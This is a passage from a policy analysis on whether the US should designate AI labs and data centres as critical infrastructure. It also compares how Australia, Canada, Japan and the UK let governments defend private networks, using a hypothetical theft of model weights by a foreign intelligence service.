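| Systems a lab runs for the Pentagon | Defence industrial base | Defense Department |
| Unreleased weights and the cluster that trains them | None clearly | None clearly |

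A lab could argue that its weights are software and so belong to the information technology sector. That argument is easier to accept for a model with millions of users than for one that only the lab's researchers have used.

The American Security Project complains that AI data centres fall under several sectors with different lead agencies. Other agencies do lead for a data centre's power and water, but CISA already leads for its computers and network connections. Making CISA the lead for a new AI sector would therefore mostly clarify a role it already partly has. The labs would gain more than the compute providers, because the labs' place in the existing sectors is less certain.

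### What designation would change

The lead agency would have to provide the sector's companies with "specialized sector-specific expertise" and support the sector's security programmes, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the agency would also have to support incident response and recovery and take part in emergency planning and exercises. A new sector would also normally get a council of companies and a council of government agencies, which would plan together.

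The practical benefits of designation include incident response, security software and real-time threat intelligence, often free, according to former Homeland Security official Matt Hayden in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026). A designated lab would also qualify more easily for CISA's threat hunting.

Designation would also make it safer for AI labs to show the government unflattering documents. A 2002 law protects "critical infrastructure information" that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security. OpenJurist's *Part B* shows that this includes vulnerability assessments, security tests and past operational problems, a much broader range than the threat indicators covered by the 2015 Sharing Act. Officials must withhold the material from public-records requests, and nobody may use the department's copy directly in a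 civil suit without the company's consent. A customer who sues can still demand the lab's own copy.

The effect on reporting duties is less certain. If CISA's incident reporting rule doesn't already cover a lab as an information technology company, the agency might have to amend the rule to include a seventeenth sector.

Several powers from earlier sections also depend on the term "critical infrastructure", including CISA's power to subpoena information identifying the owner of a vulnerable machine and the 2022 provision that lets Cyber Command respond abroad to a foreign power's campaign. Designating AI as critical infrastructure would make it easier to argue that these powers cover an attack on a lab. Designation isn't strictly necessary, because a particular system can meet the statutory definition whether or not AI has its own sector.

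### What designation would leave as it is

The statute directs lead agencies to support, coordinate and collaborate, all "consistent with applicable law". It does not authorize them to inspect a network, install a sensor or order a company to cut a connection. An agency needs authority under another statute, or the owner's consent, to do those things.

The 2024 memorandum cannot by itself give each lead agency authority to set minimum security requirements, although the American Security Project writes that it does. Some lead agencies regulate their sectors, but under separate laws. The Environmental Protection Agency is the lead agency for water, and in March 2023 it tried to make states check the cybersecurity of their water systems by reinterpreting an older statute. Several states sued, an appeals court suspended the requirement, and the agency withdrew it that October. Americans for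 Responsible Innovation seems to recognise the limit, since it separately asks Congress to let the executive set security baselines for AI.

Companies in a designated sector get no general immunity from lawsuits. The CFAA also has no exception for owners of critical infrastructure, so a power company is not allowed to hack back either.

Election systems show how designation works. After Russian hackers interfered in the 2016 presidential election, the Department of Homeland Security designated these systems as critical infrastructure in January 2017, within the government facilities sector. Some state officials feared a federal takeover, but the states continued to run their elections and could refuse federal help. Within about 14 months, election systems had two planning councils and a centre for sharing threat information. CISA stopped funding the centre in 2025, but the designation remained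 in place.

In the example intrusion, designation would help most in the weeks before the copying starts. The lab might receive a classified warning about the foreign service's methods, or rehearse its response to a theft with CISA and discover that nobody can reach the compute provider's lawyers after hours. Designation would not change who is allowed to cut the connection once the copying begins.

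### Two proposals for an AI sector

In June 2026 the American Security Project proposed making AI data centres the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. The sector would include only data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, a threshold taken from a 2025 executive order on building permits. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a wider sector that would also include AI labs, their model weights and the chip industry.

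In the example, the intruder enters through a contractor's account on the lab's office network, which uses far less than 100 megawatts. A sector limited to large data centres would cover the building that held the stolen weights, but perhaps not the lab whose network the intruder entered. A lab could also keep a terabyte of weights in its own small building, below the threshold.

Besides designation, the August paper recommends that intelligence agencies assess the risks to AI and share what they can with companies. It also recommends that Congress have CISA set up a task force to audit the physical, cyber and staff security of data centres and write enforceable standards with industry. The audit could do more than the designation against the example intrusion, because auditors might notice that a contractor's password can be used to reach the weights.

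Congress has not come close to creating a critical infrastructure sector for AI. The American Security Project offers H.R. 5927, the Securing Reliable Power for Advanced Technologies Act, as an alternative to presidential action. The bill would extend Defense Production Act authority to selected AI infrastructure projects, which might help them get electricity but would do little to protect them from hackers. Cilluffo's *Director's note* describes a bill by Senator Mark Warner that would update the security plans of critical infrastructure sectors to deal with AI-enabled hacking. Warner's bill treats AI mainly as a threat to other industries.

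### The administration's preference for voluntary agreements

As of early December 2026, the Trump administration is not publicly known to have added AI to the critical infrastructure list. It has instead treated AI companies as partners and suppliers. The June executive order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate, according to Federal News Network's *CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive* (2026). A national security memorandum the same month called for partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI, Cilluffo reports.

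*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord announced that day is voluntary. Under the milestones that officials and six companies discussed on 3 December, the companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (Channel NewsAsia, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). These controls are meant to stop models from getting into systems unexpectedly, so they are only indirectly useful against a foreign spy.

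Official wording still separates AI, which the administration has called "super intelligence" since a September order, from critical infrastructure. A joint statement of 2 December by the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA, quoted in The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026), lists AI developers, cloud companies and chip makers separately from "our critical infrastructure providers". But such wording can be given too much weight. TechRadar's *The White House says it no longer considers data storage* reports that an August strategy gave less emphasis to data centres as a critical technology, but the strategy guides science policy and doesn't alter the 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

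### Objections to a new sector

Each addition to the list of critical infrastructure makes it a little less useful for deciding what to protect first. Auburn (2025), a university issue brief, argues that thirty years of broadening the term has weakened officials' ability to set priorities. This objection is strongest against the August proposal, which would put chip designers and AI delivery platforms in the same sector as the few buildings that hold frontier model weights. Americans for Responsible Innovation tries to address it by asking CISA and the federal standards laboratory to classify AI systems by risk.

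CISA would also need enough staff. Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026) reports that in June the agency had an initial plan to hire 329 "mission-critical" staff and expected to make about 180 tentative offers by the end of the month. The homeland security secretary had said the agency needed roughly 600. Even if all 180 people accepted, they would fill only about 30 percent of that need. Without extra staff, giving AI labs higher priority would make hospitals or water companies wait longer for help.

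Designation itself adds few duties, so the burden on companies depends on what follows it. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) explains that data centre developers already deal with foreign investment reviews, a Justice Department data security programme and export controls. The American Security Project wants a single federal framework to simplify the current rules. But a president cannot cancel state laws by designating a new sector, so unless Congress acts, any new federal requirements would add to the existing ones.

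Designation might give large labs an advantage over small ones. Large labs could send staff to every council meeting, where they would help write the standards and hear the government's warnings first. If a later rule cost every lab $20 million a year, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a lab that earns $20 billion and 20 percent for one that earns $100 million. Applying the rule only to the most capable models would spare most small companies, but not one that trained such a model cheaply. That company's weights would be just as valuable to a thief, so subsidising its security would be better than exempting it.

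### Which agency should lead

Hayden predicted a bureaucratic turf war over AI security. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that the Commerce and Treasury departments already have significant roles in AI policy. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the president has since put Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of an AI task force that includes the Treasury secretary.

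The August paper doesn't name a lead agency, but its co-author Jessica Maksimov told Johnson that CISA made the most sense because of its legal mission, its eight existing sectors and its experience with problems that cross industries. Commerce also has a good claim, because it houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, and controls exports of AI chips. Clayton's office could get intelligence to labs quickly, but American companies and their foreign customers would probably be uneasy with an intelligence official as their main contact.

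CISA is still the best choice to lead, mainly because a different lead would make every large cloud company answer to two agencies for the same building. Some sectors have joint leads, so Commerce could share the role and supply the knowledge of how models work. CISA's staff shortage is a problem under any of these arrangements, since the other departments would have to build an incident response team from nothing.

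### A subsector, a list of companies or defence work

The president could get most of the benefit without a new sector.

| Option | Who would be in it | What it would add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI sector | Labs, compute providers, perhaps chip companies | A lead agency, councils and plans for AI | Overlap with information technology |
| AI subsector of information technology | Labs and their compute providers | Similar planning under the present lead agency | AI would compete with the rest of the sector for attention |
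| List of vital companies | A few named labs and providers | Priority for scarce help | Unlisted companies get less |
| Defence-contractor status | Companies with qualifying military work | Access to the NSA's contractor services | Depends on keeping the work |

The review in the 2021 defence act also covers subsectors, which gives them a basis in law. Listing individual entities has precedent too. The 2024 memorandum told CISA to identify "systemically important entities", and Americans for Responsible Innovation wants AI companies among them. An earlier list, under a 2013 order, left out commercial information technology products and consumer services, which could have excluded a chatbot no matter how many people relied on it.

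CISA has begun to favour this narrower approach. In May its acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency was working to prioritise particular owners and operators and write "joint action plans" with them, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense*. He said the aim was to recover quickly rather than prevent every incident. That aim suits a power company better than an AI lab, because restoring service after an attack doesn't make stolen weights secret again.

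Defence-contractor status is the weakest basis for a general policy because it makes a model's protection depend on who buys it. A model remains just as attractive to a foreign intelligence service after the Pentagon ends its contract.

An AI subsector with a short list of companies looks like the best of these options. It avoids an argument about whether chip factories belong, keeps CISA as the lead, and directs CISA's few specialists to the companies a foreign state is most likely to attack. Labs should be listed based on what a thief could do with their model weights, even if a week-long outage of their services would matter little. Companies should also be able to apply to join the list, since a small lab may know before the government does that its newest model is worth stealing.

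## How other countries let government defend private systems

Australian ministers can send an intelligence agency onto a company's network against the company's wishes. Canada lets its intelligence agency onto a network only when the owner asks in writing. Japan's police and military may disable the servers that an attack comes from. Britain relies mainly on security duties for data centres. None of these countries designed its law for frontier AI labs, and each law leaves some doubt about whether a lab's newest model weights would qualify for protection.

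The British column in the table describes a bill that was still before Parliament in autumn 2026.

| | Australia | Canada | Japan | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident that no existing regulation can handle | An owner wants help with a designated system | A cyberattack that threatens serious harm | A threat to national security |
| Who decides | The home affairs minister; for intervention, also the prime minister and defence minister | The defence minister and an independent commissioner | Police or the prime minister, normally with a commission's approval | A government minister |
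| Must the owner agree? | No | Yes, in writing | No | No |
| What officials may do | Give orders, or work on the company's computers | Put tools on the network and collect data | Analyse cross-border traffic data and disable attacking servers | Give orders |
| Main safeguards | Last resort, 20-day limit, reports to ministers and a parliamentary committee | Consent, the commissioner's review, one-year limit | No reading of message content, an oversight commission | Tests of necessity and proportionality |
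| Publicly known use | No intervention | At least three authorisations | None | Not yet law |

In the examples below, the lab, its data centre and the relay server are all in the country whose law is under discussion.

### Australia's power of last resort

During a serious incident, Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* lets the government demand information from a company, order the company to act, or ask the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) to do the work itself. ASD gathers foreign signals intelligence and defends networks, so it is the closest Australian equivalent of the NSA.

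Parliament added these powers in 2021. Conventus Law notes that a 2024 amendment extended them beyond cyber incidents, but ASD may still intervene only in a cyber incident. The procedure, which the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Government assistance in practice* sets out as a chart, has several steps:

1. The department's secretary, its most senior official, asks the home affairs minister to authorise particular acts.
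2. The minister must find a material risk of serious harm to national security, defence, or economic or social stability, and conclude that no existing regulatory system offers an effective response.
3. The minister must also conclude that an order to the company would not be enough, and that the company is "unwilling or unable" to take all reasonable steps. The acts must be necessary, proportionate and technically feasible.
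4. The company gets a draft and 24 hours to comment, unless the delay would defeat the purpose.
5. The prime minister and the defence minister must both agree. They can do so orally if they put it in writing within 48 hours.
6. ASD carries out the acts in the authorisation.

Those acts can include copying or deleting data, changing how a computer works, or disconnecting or removing it. If the company refuses entry, ASD staff may enter anyway, and police may use reasonable force against property but not against people. The officials involved are immune from civil and criminal proceedings. They may not take offensive action against the attacker, and Australia's ban on intercepting communications still applies to them.

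The minister can authorise an intervention for up to 20 days without first getting a judge's approval, and can issue another authorisation. The watchdog for the intelligence agencies gets a copy of the authorisation within 48 hours. ASD must report to ministers on what it did and whether it worked, and a parliamentary committee also gets a report.

The law firm Lander & Rogers expected ministers to use these powers carefully, and no ASD intervention under the Act is publicly known. An independent review in early 2026 found that the Act had laid a strong foundation, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Proposed amendments to streamline and modernise the SOCI Act 2018*. That finding covers the whole Act and is little evidence of how ASD would perform inside a company's network.

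A less drastic power might do more against a patient intruder. The minister can declare a critical asset a "system of national significance", and the secretary can then require its operator to send ASD regular reports about how the system is running. If the operator lacks the technical ability, the secretary can make it install software that sends the information automatically. The software must not collect personal information, and each notice lasts up to a year. Data-flow records from this software could reveal an intruder weeks before he starts copying data.

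### Would Australia's law cover a frontier lab?

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers data storage and processing, but a data centre counts as critical only if its operator knowingly uses it wholly or primarily to handle important data for a government body or for a company that runs other critical infrastructure. A cluster that a provider rents to an AI lab would usually not qualify. Nicholls, in *Submission on the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 review*, calls the lack of explicit coverage for AI services a critical gap.

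Ministers can get around this by privately declaring an asset critical. In a serious incident that affects a critical asset, their powers also extend to other assets in the same sector. The theft of model weights fits Australian law better than the American definition of critical infrastructure, because Australian law counts a loss of confidentiality as harm even if the system keeps running.

The Act mostly excludes assets outside Australia. An American lab's training cluster in Texas is therefore beyond ASD's reach, but ASD might be able to reach a copy of the weights that the lab keeps in Sydney to serve local customers. The permitted acts include copying data, with no exception for model weights. Labs should consider this when choosing where to put their serving sites.

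In the example intrusion, a 24-hour consultation would take longer than the 22 hours needed to copy the model. If the ministers skipped the consultation and approved an intervention at 11:07 p.m., four hours after the alarm, the thief would already have 230 gigabytes, or 23 percent of the model, on the slower connection. On the faster one, he would have finished almost three hours before the approval.

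The ministers probably could not intervene anyway, because the lab and its provider are trying to stop the theft. When more than one company is responsible for an asset, the minister must consider them together, so a provider that can cut the connection makes up for a lab that cannot.

An order could be more useful than an intervention, and it doesn't need the prime minister's agreement. If the relay counts as part of the data storage sector, the minister could order an unwilling hosting company to disconnect it. American agencies have no ordinary power to do that at short notice. A company that obeys in good faith is immune from claims for damages, and so is a contractor that helps it comply. The American 2015 Sharing Act does not give defenders that immunity when they block traffic.

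### Canada's defence by invitation

In *Proposed Authorities & Capabilities for CSE* (2017), Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), summarised a plan to put its security tools on non-government systems "upon request". Parliament made the plan law in the *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019).

The defence minister must first designate the system, or a class of systems, as important to the government. The owner or operator must then make a written request for help. The minister can then authorise CSE to enter the system and collect information stored on it or passing through it, but only to protect the system from mischief, unauthorised use or disruption. The example of theft through a contractor's account qualifies because it is an unauthorised use.

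Before CSE can start, the Intelligence Commissioner, normally a retired judge, must review whether the minister's conclusions were reasonable. An authorisation can last up to a year. In an emergency, the minister can authorise up to five days of work without waiting for the commissioner. CSE may use or keep information about Canadians only if it is essential to identifying, isolating, preventing or mitigating harm to the system.

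Canada's power, unlike Australia's power of intervention, is in regular use. The Intelligence Commissioner's *Decision and Reasons* (2025) of 2 July concerns an authorisation for systems outside the federal government. The Commissioner's *Reasons of Decision* concerns another from 2024, and the Commissioner considered at least one more in 2025. It is hard to tell how often private companies ask for help, because "non-federal" systems can belong to a province as well as a company, and the published copies of these top secret documents omit some passages.

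The minister would first have to designate a Canadian lab's systems, and no rule guarantees this. Either the lab or its compute provider could then ask the government to defend them, because the Act allows a request from the owner or the operator. This suits a lab that rents its data centre, although it would be sensible for the lab and the provider to make the request together.

Canada's design would help most before Friday evening. If the lab had signed up months earlier, CSE's tools would already be on its network when the intruder began using the contractor's account, and the agency might recognise his methods from its work abroad. A request made after the alarm would do little to stop a copy that takes 2.2 hours, even with the emergency procedure. In the United States, the NSA offers defence contractors a much more limited service that checks their internet lookups.

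The lab's request would not let CSE search the relay, which belongs to someone else. CSE has a separate power to disrupt attackers' servers, but only outside Canada. Renting a server inside Canada therefore helps an intruder much as renting one inside the United States does.

### Japan's power over the attacking server

Japan's parliament passed active cyber defence laws on 16 May 2025, and the government planned to have the full system working by 2027, Science Japan reports. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* describes two bills. The main bill covers cooperation with companies and the use of communications data. The companion bill revised 18 existing laws, including those on the police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military.

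Japan's government may analyse technical data about communications that cross the country's borders. According to *New Legislation Signals Japan’s Shift to “Active” Cyber Defense*, this includes internet addresses, transmission times and the strings of characters that tell a computer to run a command. Officials may not analyse the "substantive content" of private messages, because Article 21 of Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications. An independent commission monitors their work.

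Japan's police and military can also enter a computer used in an attack and disable it. Police respond first, and the prime minister can order the military to respond to especially sophisticated and organised attacks from abroad. Digital Watch's *Japan approves preemptive cyberdefence law* says the independent commission must approve every such action beforehand, but the law lets police act without approval and notify the commission afterwards if there is no time.

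Whether Japan's law covers an AI lab depends on the part of the law. *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, explains that the duty to report incidents falls on infrastructure operators designated under a 2022 economic security law. These include electricity and railway companies. A frontier lab is not obviously one of them, although a telecommunications company that also runs data centres might be. The police power depends more on the harm an attack could cause than on the victim's industry, so it could protect a lab that is not a designated operator.

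Under the Japanese design, the government could not analyse the transfer from the data centre to the relay, because it stays inside Japan. It could analyse the transfer from the relay to the foreign service, which crosses the border. The technical data might show a new server sending a large file to an address that intelligence analysts already know. Police could then disable the server without the hosting company's consent.

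Police would still have to act quickly, because a relay that forwards data as it arrives gets it to the thief with little delay. The law is also mainly meant to stop attacks, so it is less clear that police could delete a stolen file from a server no longer being used in the theft.

If the file had reached a server abroad, Japanese officials could pursue it there too. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* says the law lets police and the military disable foreign servers, which raises the same questions about sovereignty as an American operation would. No operation under the new powers, in Japan or abroad, is publicly known.

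### Britain's data centre duties

The British government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. Like an American designation, this brought companies into closer contact with the government but gave it no power over their networks. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would add legal duties by making data centres an essential service.

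Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that the UK bill would cover data centres with at least 1 megawatt of power for computing, or 10 megawatts if the operator uses the site only for its own needs. Any frontier training site would easily exceed both thresholds. The bill would also cover foreign operators that provide the service in the UK, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, would supervise them.

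The duties would apply to the data centre, so they might not cover the office network where the example intruder enters. A British lab would have a stronger reason to check its provider's security, but Ofcom might have no authority over the lab's own contractor accounts.

The bill would also allow ministers to issue national security directions, according to BCLP's *Meeting the cyber security challenge*. A minister could presumably order a data centre to cut a connection, but would rely on the company's engineers to cut it. Operators would have to send a first report within 24 hours of learning about a serious incident. If the alarm sounded at 7:07 p.m. on Friday, the report would be due at 7:07 p.m. on Saturday, almost three hours after the slower copy had finished.

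The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had reached the report stage in the House of Lords, one of its last steps, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. On 12 October the government said it would explore strengthening the bill against AI-related risks and look at how companies could report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it tabled an amendment to help officials learn how AI security incidents happen (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The bill is not publicly known to have become law. Even after it does, most of its duties are expected to wait for further regulations, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*.

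Private defenders in Britain face much the same limits as American ones. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime and has no special defence for researchers who are trying to help. Security companies have campaigned for one, and in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, subject to safeguards. No such defence is publicly known to be in force. A defence of this kind might protect an engineer who scanned the relay for flaws and warned its owner, but it would be unlikely to protect one who logged in to delete the weights.

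### Objections to compulsory intervention

Technology companies opposed Australia's intervention power before it became law. Microsoft told a parliamentary committee that government staff who entered a complicated system during an incident could make things worse, and that the company's own engineers understood it better. The Australian Signals Directorate would have this problem at an AI lab's training cluster, and so would the FBI.

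The Australian government replied that intervention would be a last resort. The Act's tests support that, and a minister can't authorise acts that aren't technically feasible. But the minister has to rely on advice about feasibility, and the best-informed people may work for the company that objects. The reply gives more assurance that the government won't intervene unnecessarily than that a necessary intervention would work.

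Letting the minister act without a judge's approval is harder to defend. It allows a quick response, and involving the prime minister makes a casual intervention unlikely. But all three decision-makers belong to the same government, and the watchdog may not learn of the decision for up to two days, by which time ASD could have copied a lab's weights.

In Canada, the argument has been about what the government may do with the data. Civil-liberties groups objected to a separate proposal, Bill C-26, that would have let ministers give orders to telecommunications companies and required other infrastructure operators to share security information. OpenMedia's *Bill C-26 Joint Submission to the House of Commons Standing Committee* asked Parliament to let CSE use the information only for cyber security. A witness, Stephen Bolton, replied that CSE would gain no new authorities, according to openparliament.ca.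 He also said that CSE can use information from one part of its work in another if it meets the conditions in its statute, which is close to what the critics feared.

Japanese critics object to both monitoring and disruption. Japan Press Weekly's *Gov’t strategy will allow for constant surveillance of general public* (2025) warns of constant surveillance and argues that disabling a foreign server could amount to a pre-emptive act of war. The government answers the surveillance complaint by citing the ban on reading content and the independent commission. That answer is reasonable as long as the data reveal only technical details, but a log of who contacted whom can reveal a good deal about a person even if no one reads the messages.

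British peers disagree about how much power the government should have over private technology. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Holmes criticised government amendments that could make companies submit technology contracts to officials for security clearance before signing. Lord Clement-Jones proposed a "kill switch" to let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone used it as a weapon. The government resisted, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". Microsoft wants to avoid a cloud company having to meet two sets of duties for the same building.

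Compulsion matters less in a theft than its supporters and critics tend to assume. A company that cannot stop a foreign intelligence service will usually accept competent help, so consent is enough. Compulsion helps when the company refuses or cannot be reached. It may also encourage a reluctant company to negotiate, since ministers can give an order if talks fail. A power to order a connection cut provides most of these benefits, with much less risk than letting an intelligence agency operate the company's machines.

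### What Congress could copy

Many of the obstacles to these designs in the United States are ordinary statutes. Congress could change the privacy laws, create an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act, or give the NSA a mandate to help private companies, but it cannot change the Constitution by passing a statute.

| Element | Could Congress adopt it? | Main constitutional issue |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian help at the owner's request | Yes | The owner can't consent for everyone else on the network |
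| Australian or British orders to a company | Yes, with a prompt way to challenge them | Due process |
| Australian immunity for companies that obey | Largely | Little for ordinary damages claims |
| Australian government work on a network without consent | Only with court approval or a narrow emergency rule | Unreasonable searches; compensation for property |
| Japanese analysis of cross-border traffic data | Perhaps, for addresses and times | Searches of Americans' communications |
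| Japanese disabling of a server inside the country | Yes, with a warrant or in an emergency | Searches and seizures |

Canada's model would be the easiest to adopt. The FBI and CISA can already work on a lab's network with its consent, so the main change would be letting the NSA do the same for a lab with no defence contract. Congress could copy the Canadian rule that an authorisation prevails over other statutes, which would settle doubts about the Wiretap Act. The Fourth Amendment would still protect customers, so the lab would need their consent, or the tools would have to avoid their messages.

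An order to cut a connection should also be possible. When delay is dangerous, American officials may sometimes act first and hold a hearing later. In 1908 the Supreme Court let a city seize food it considered unfit without first holding a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. A short-term order to disconnect a relay can be justified in a similar way if the company hosting it can quickly get before a judge. Congress already gives the energy secretary emergency powers over the electricity grid, and it could add Australia's protection from lawsuits for anyone who obeys an order.

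Compulsory entry is more difficult under US law. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a rule that required hotels to show police their guest records on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. Emergencies are an exception to both rulings, but an Australian authorisation lasts 20 days, and in most emergencies there is time to find a judge sooner than that.

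Property rights are a further obstacle. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had to pay farm owners if it let union organisers onto their land. Australia's Act also provides for compensation when the government acquires property. The Court made exceptions for some emergencies and for reasonable inspections attached to a licence or another government benefit. Congress could use the exception for benefits by offering labs priority help, or protection from some lawsuits, if they agree in advance to limited government access during an attack. Labs could refuse, so this arrangement would be closer to Canada's than to Australia's.

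Traffic analysis like Japan's would divide American courts. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that police do not need a warrant to record the numbers a person dials, and lower courts have mostly treated internet addresses the same way. In 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for long-term records of a mobile phone's location, partly because they reveal so much about its owner. Continuous analysis of all traffic crossing the American border would raise the same concern on a much larger scale. Examining command strings, as Japan's law permits, would be even riskier legally because a court could treat them as the content of a communication.

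Congress might also struggle to copy Canada's independent commissioner or Japan's commission. The Supreme Court has widened the president's power to dismiss the heads of executive agencies, so a president could dismiss an American official in that role for refusing an authorisation. A president cannot dismiss federal judges, however, and those on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already hear secret evidence. The court could review emergency orders if Congress gave it the task and kept a judge on call at weekends.
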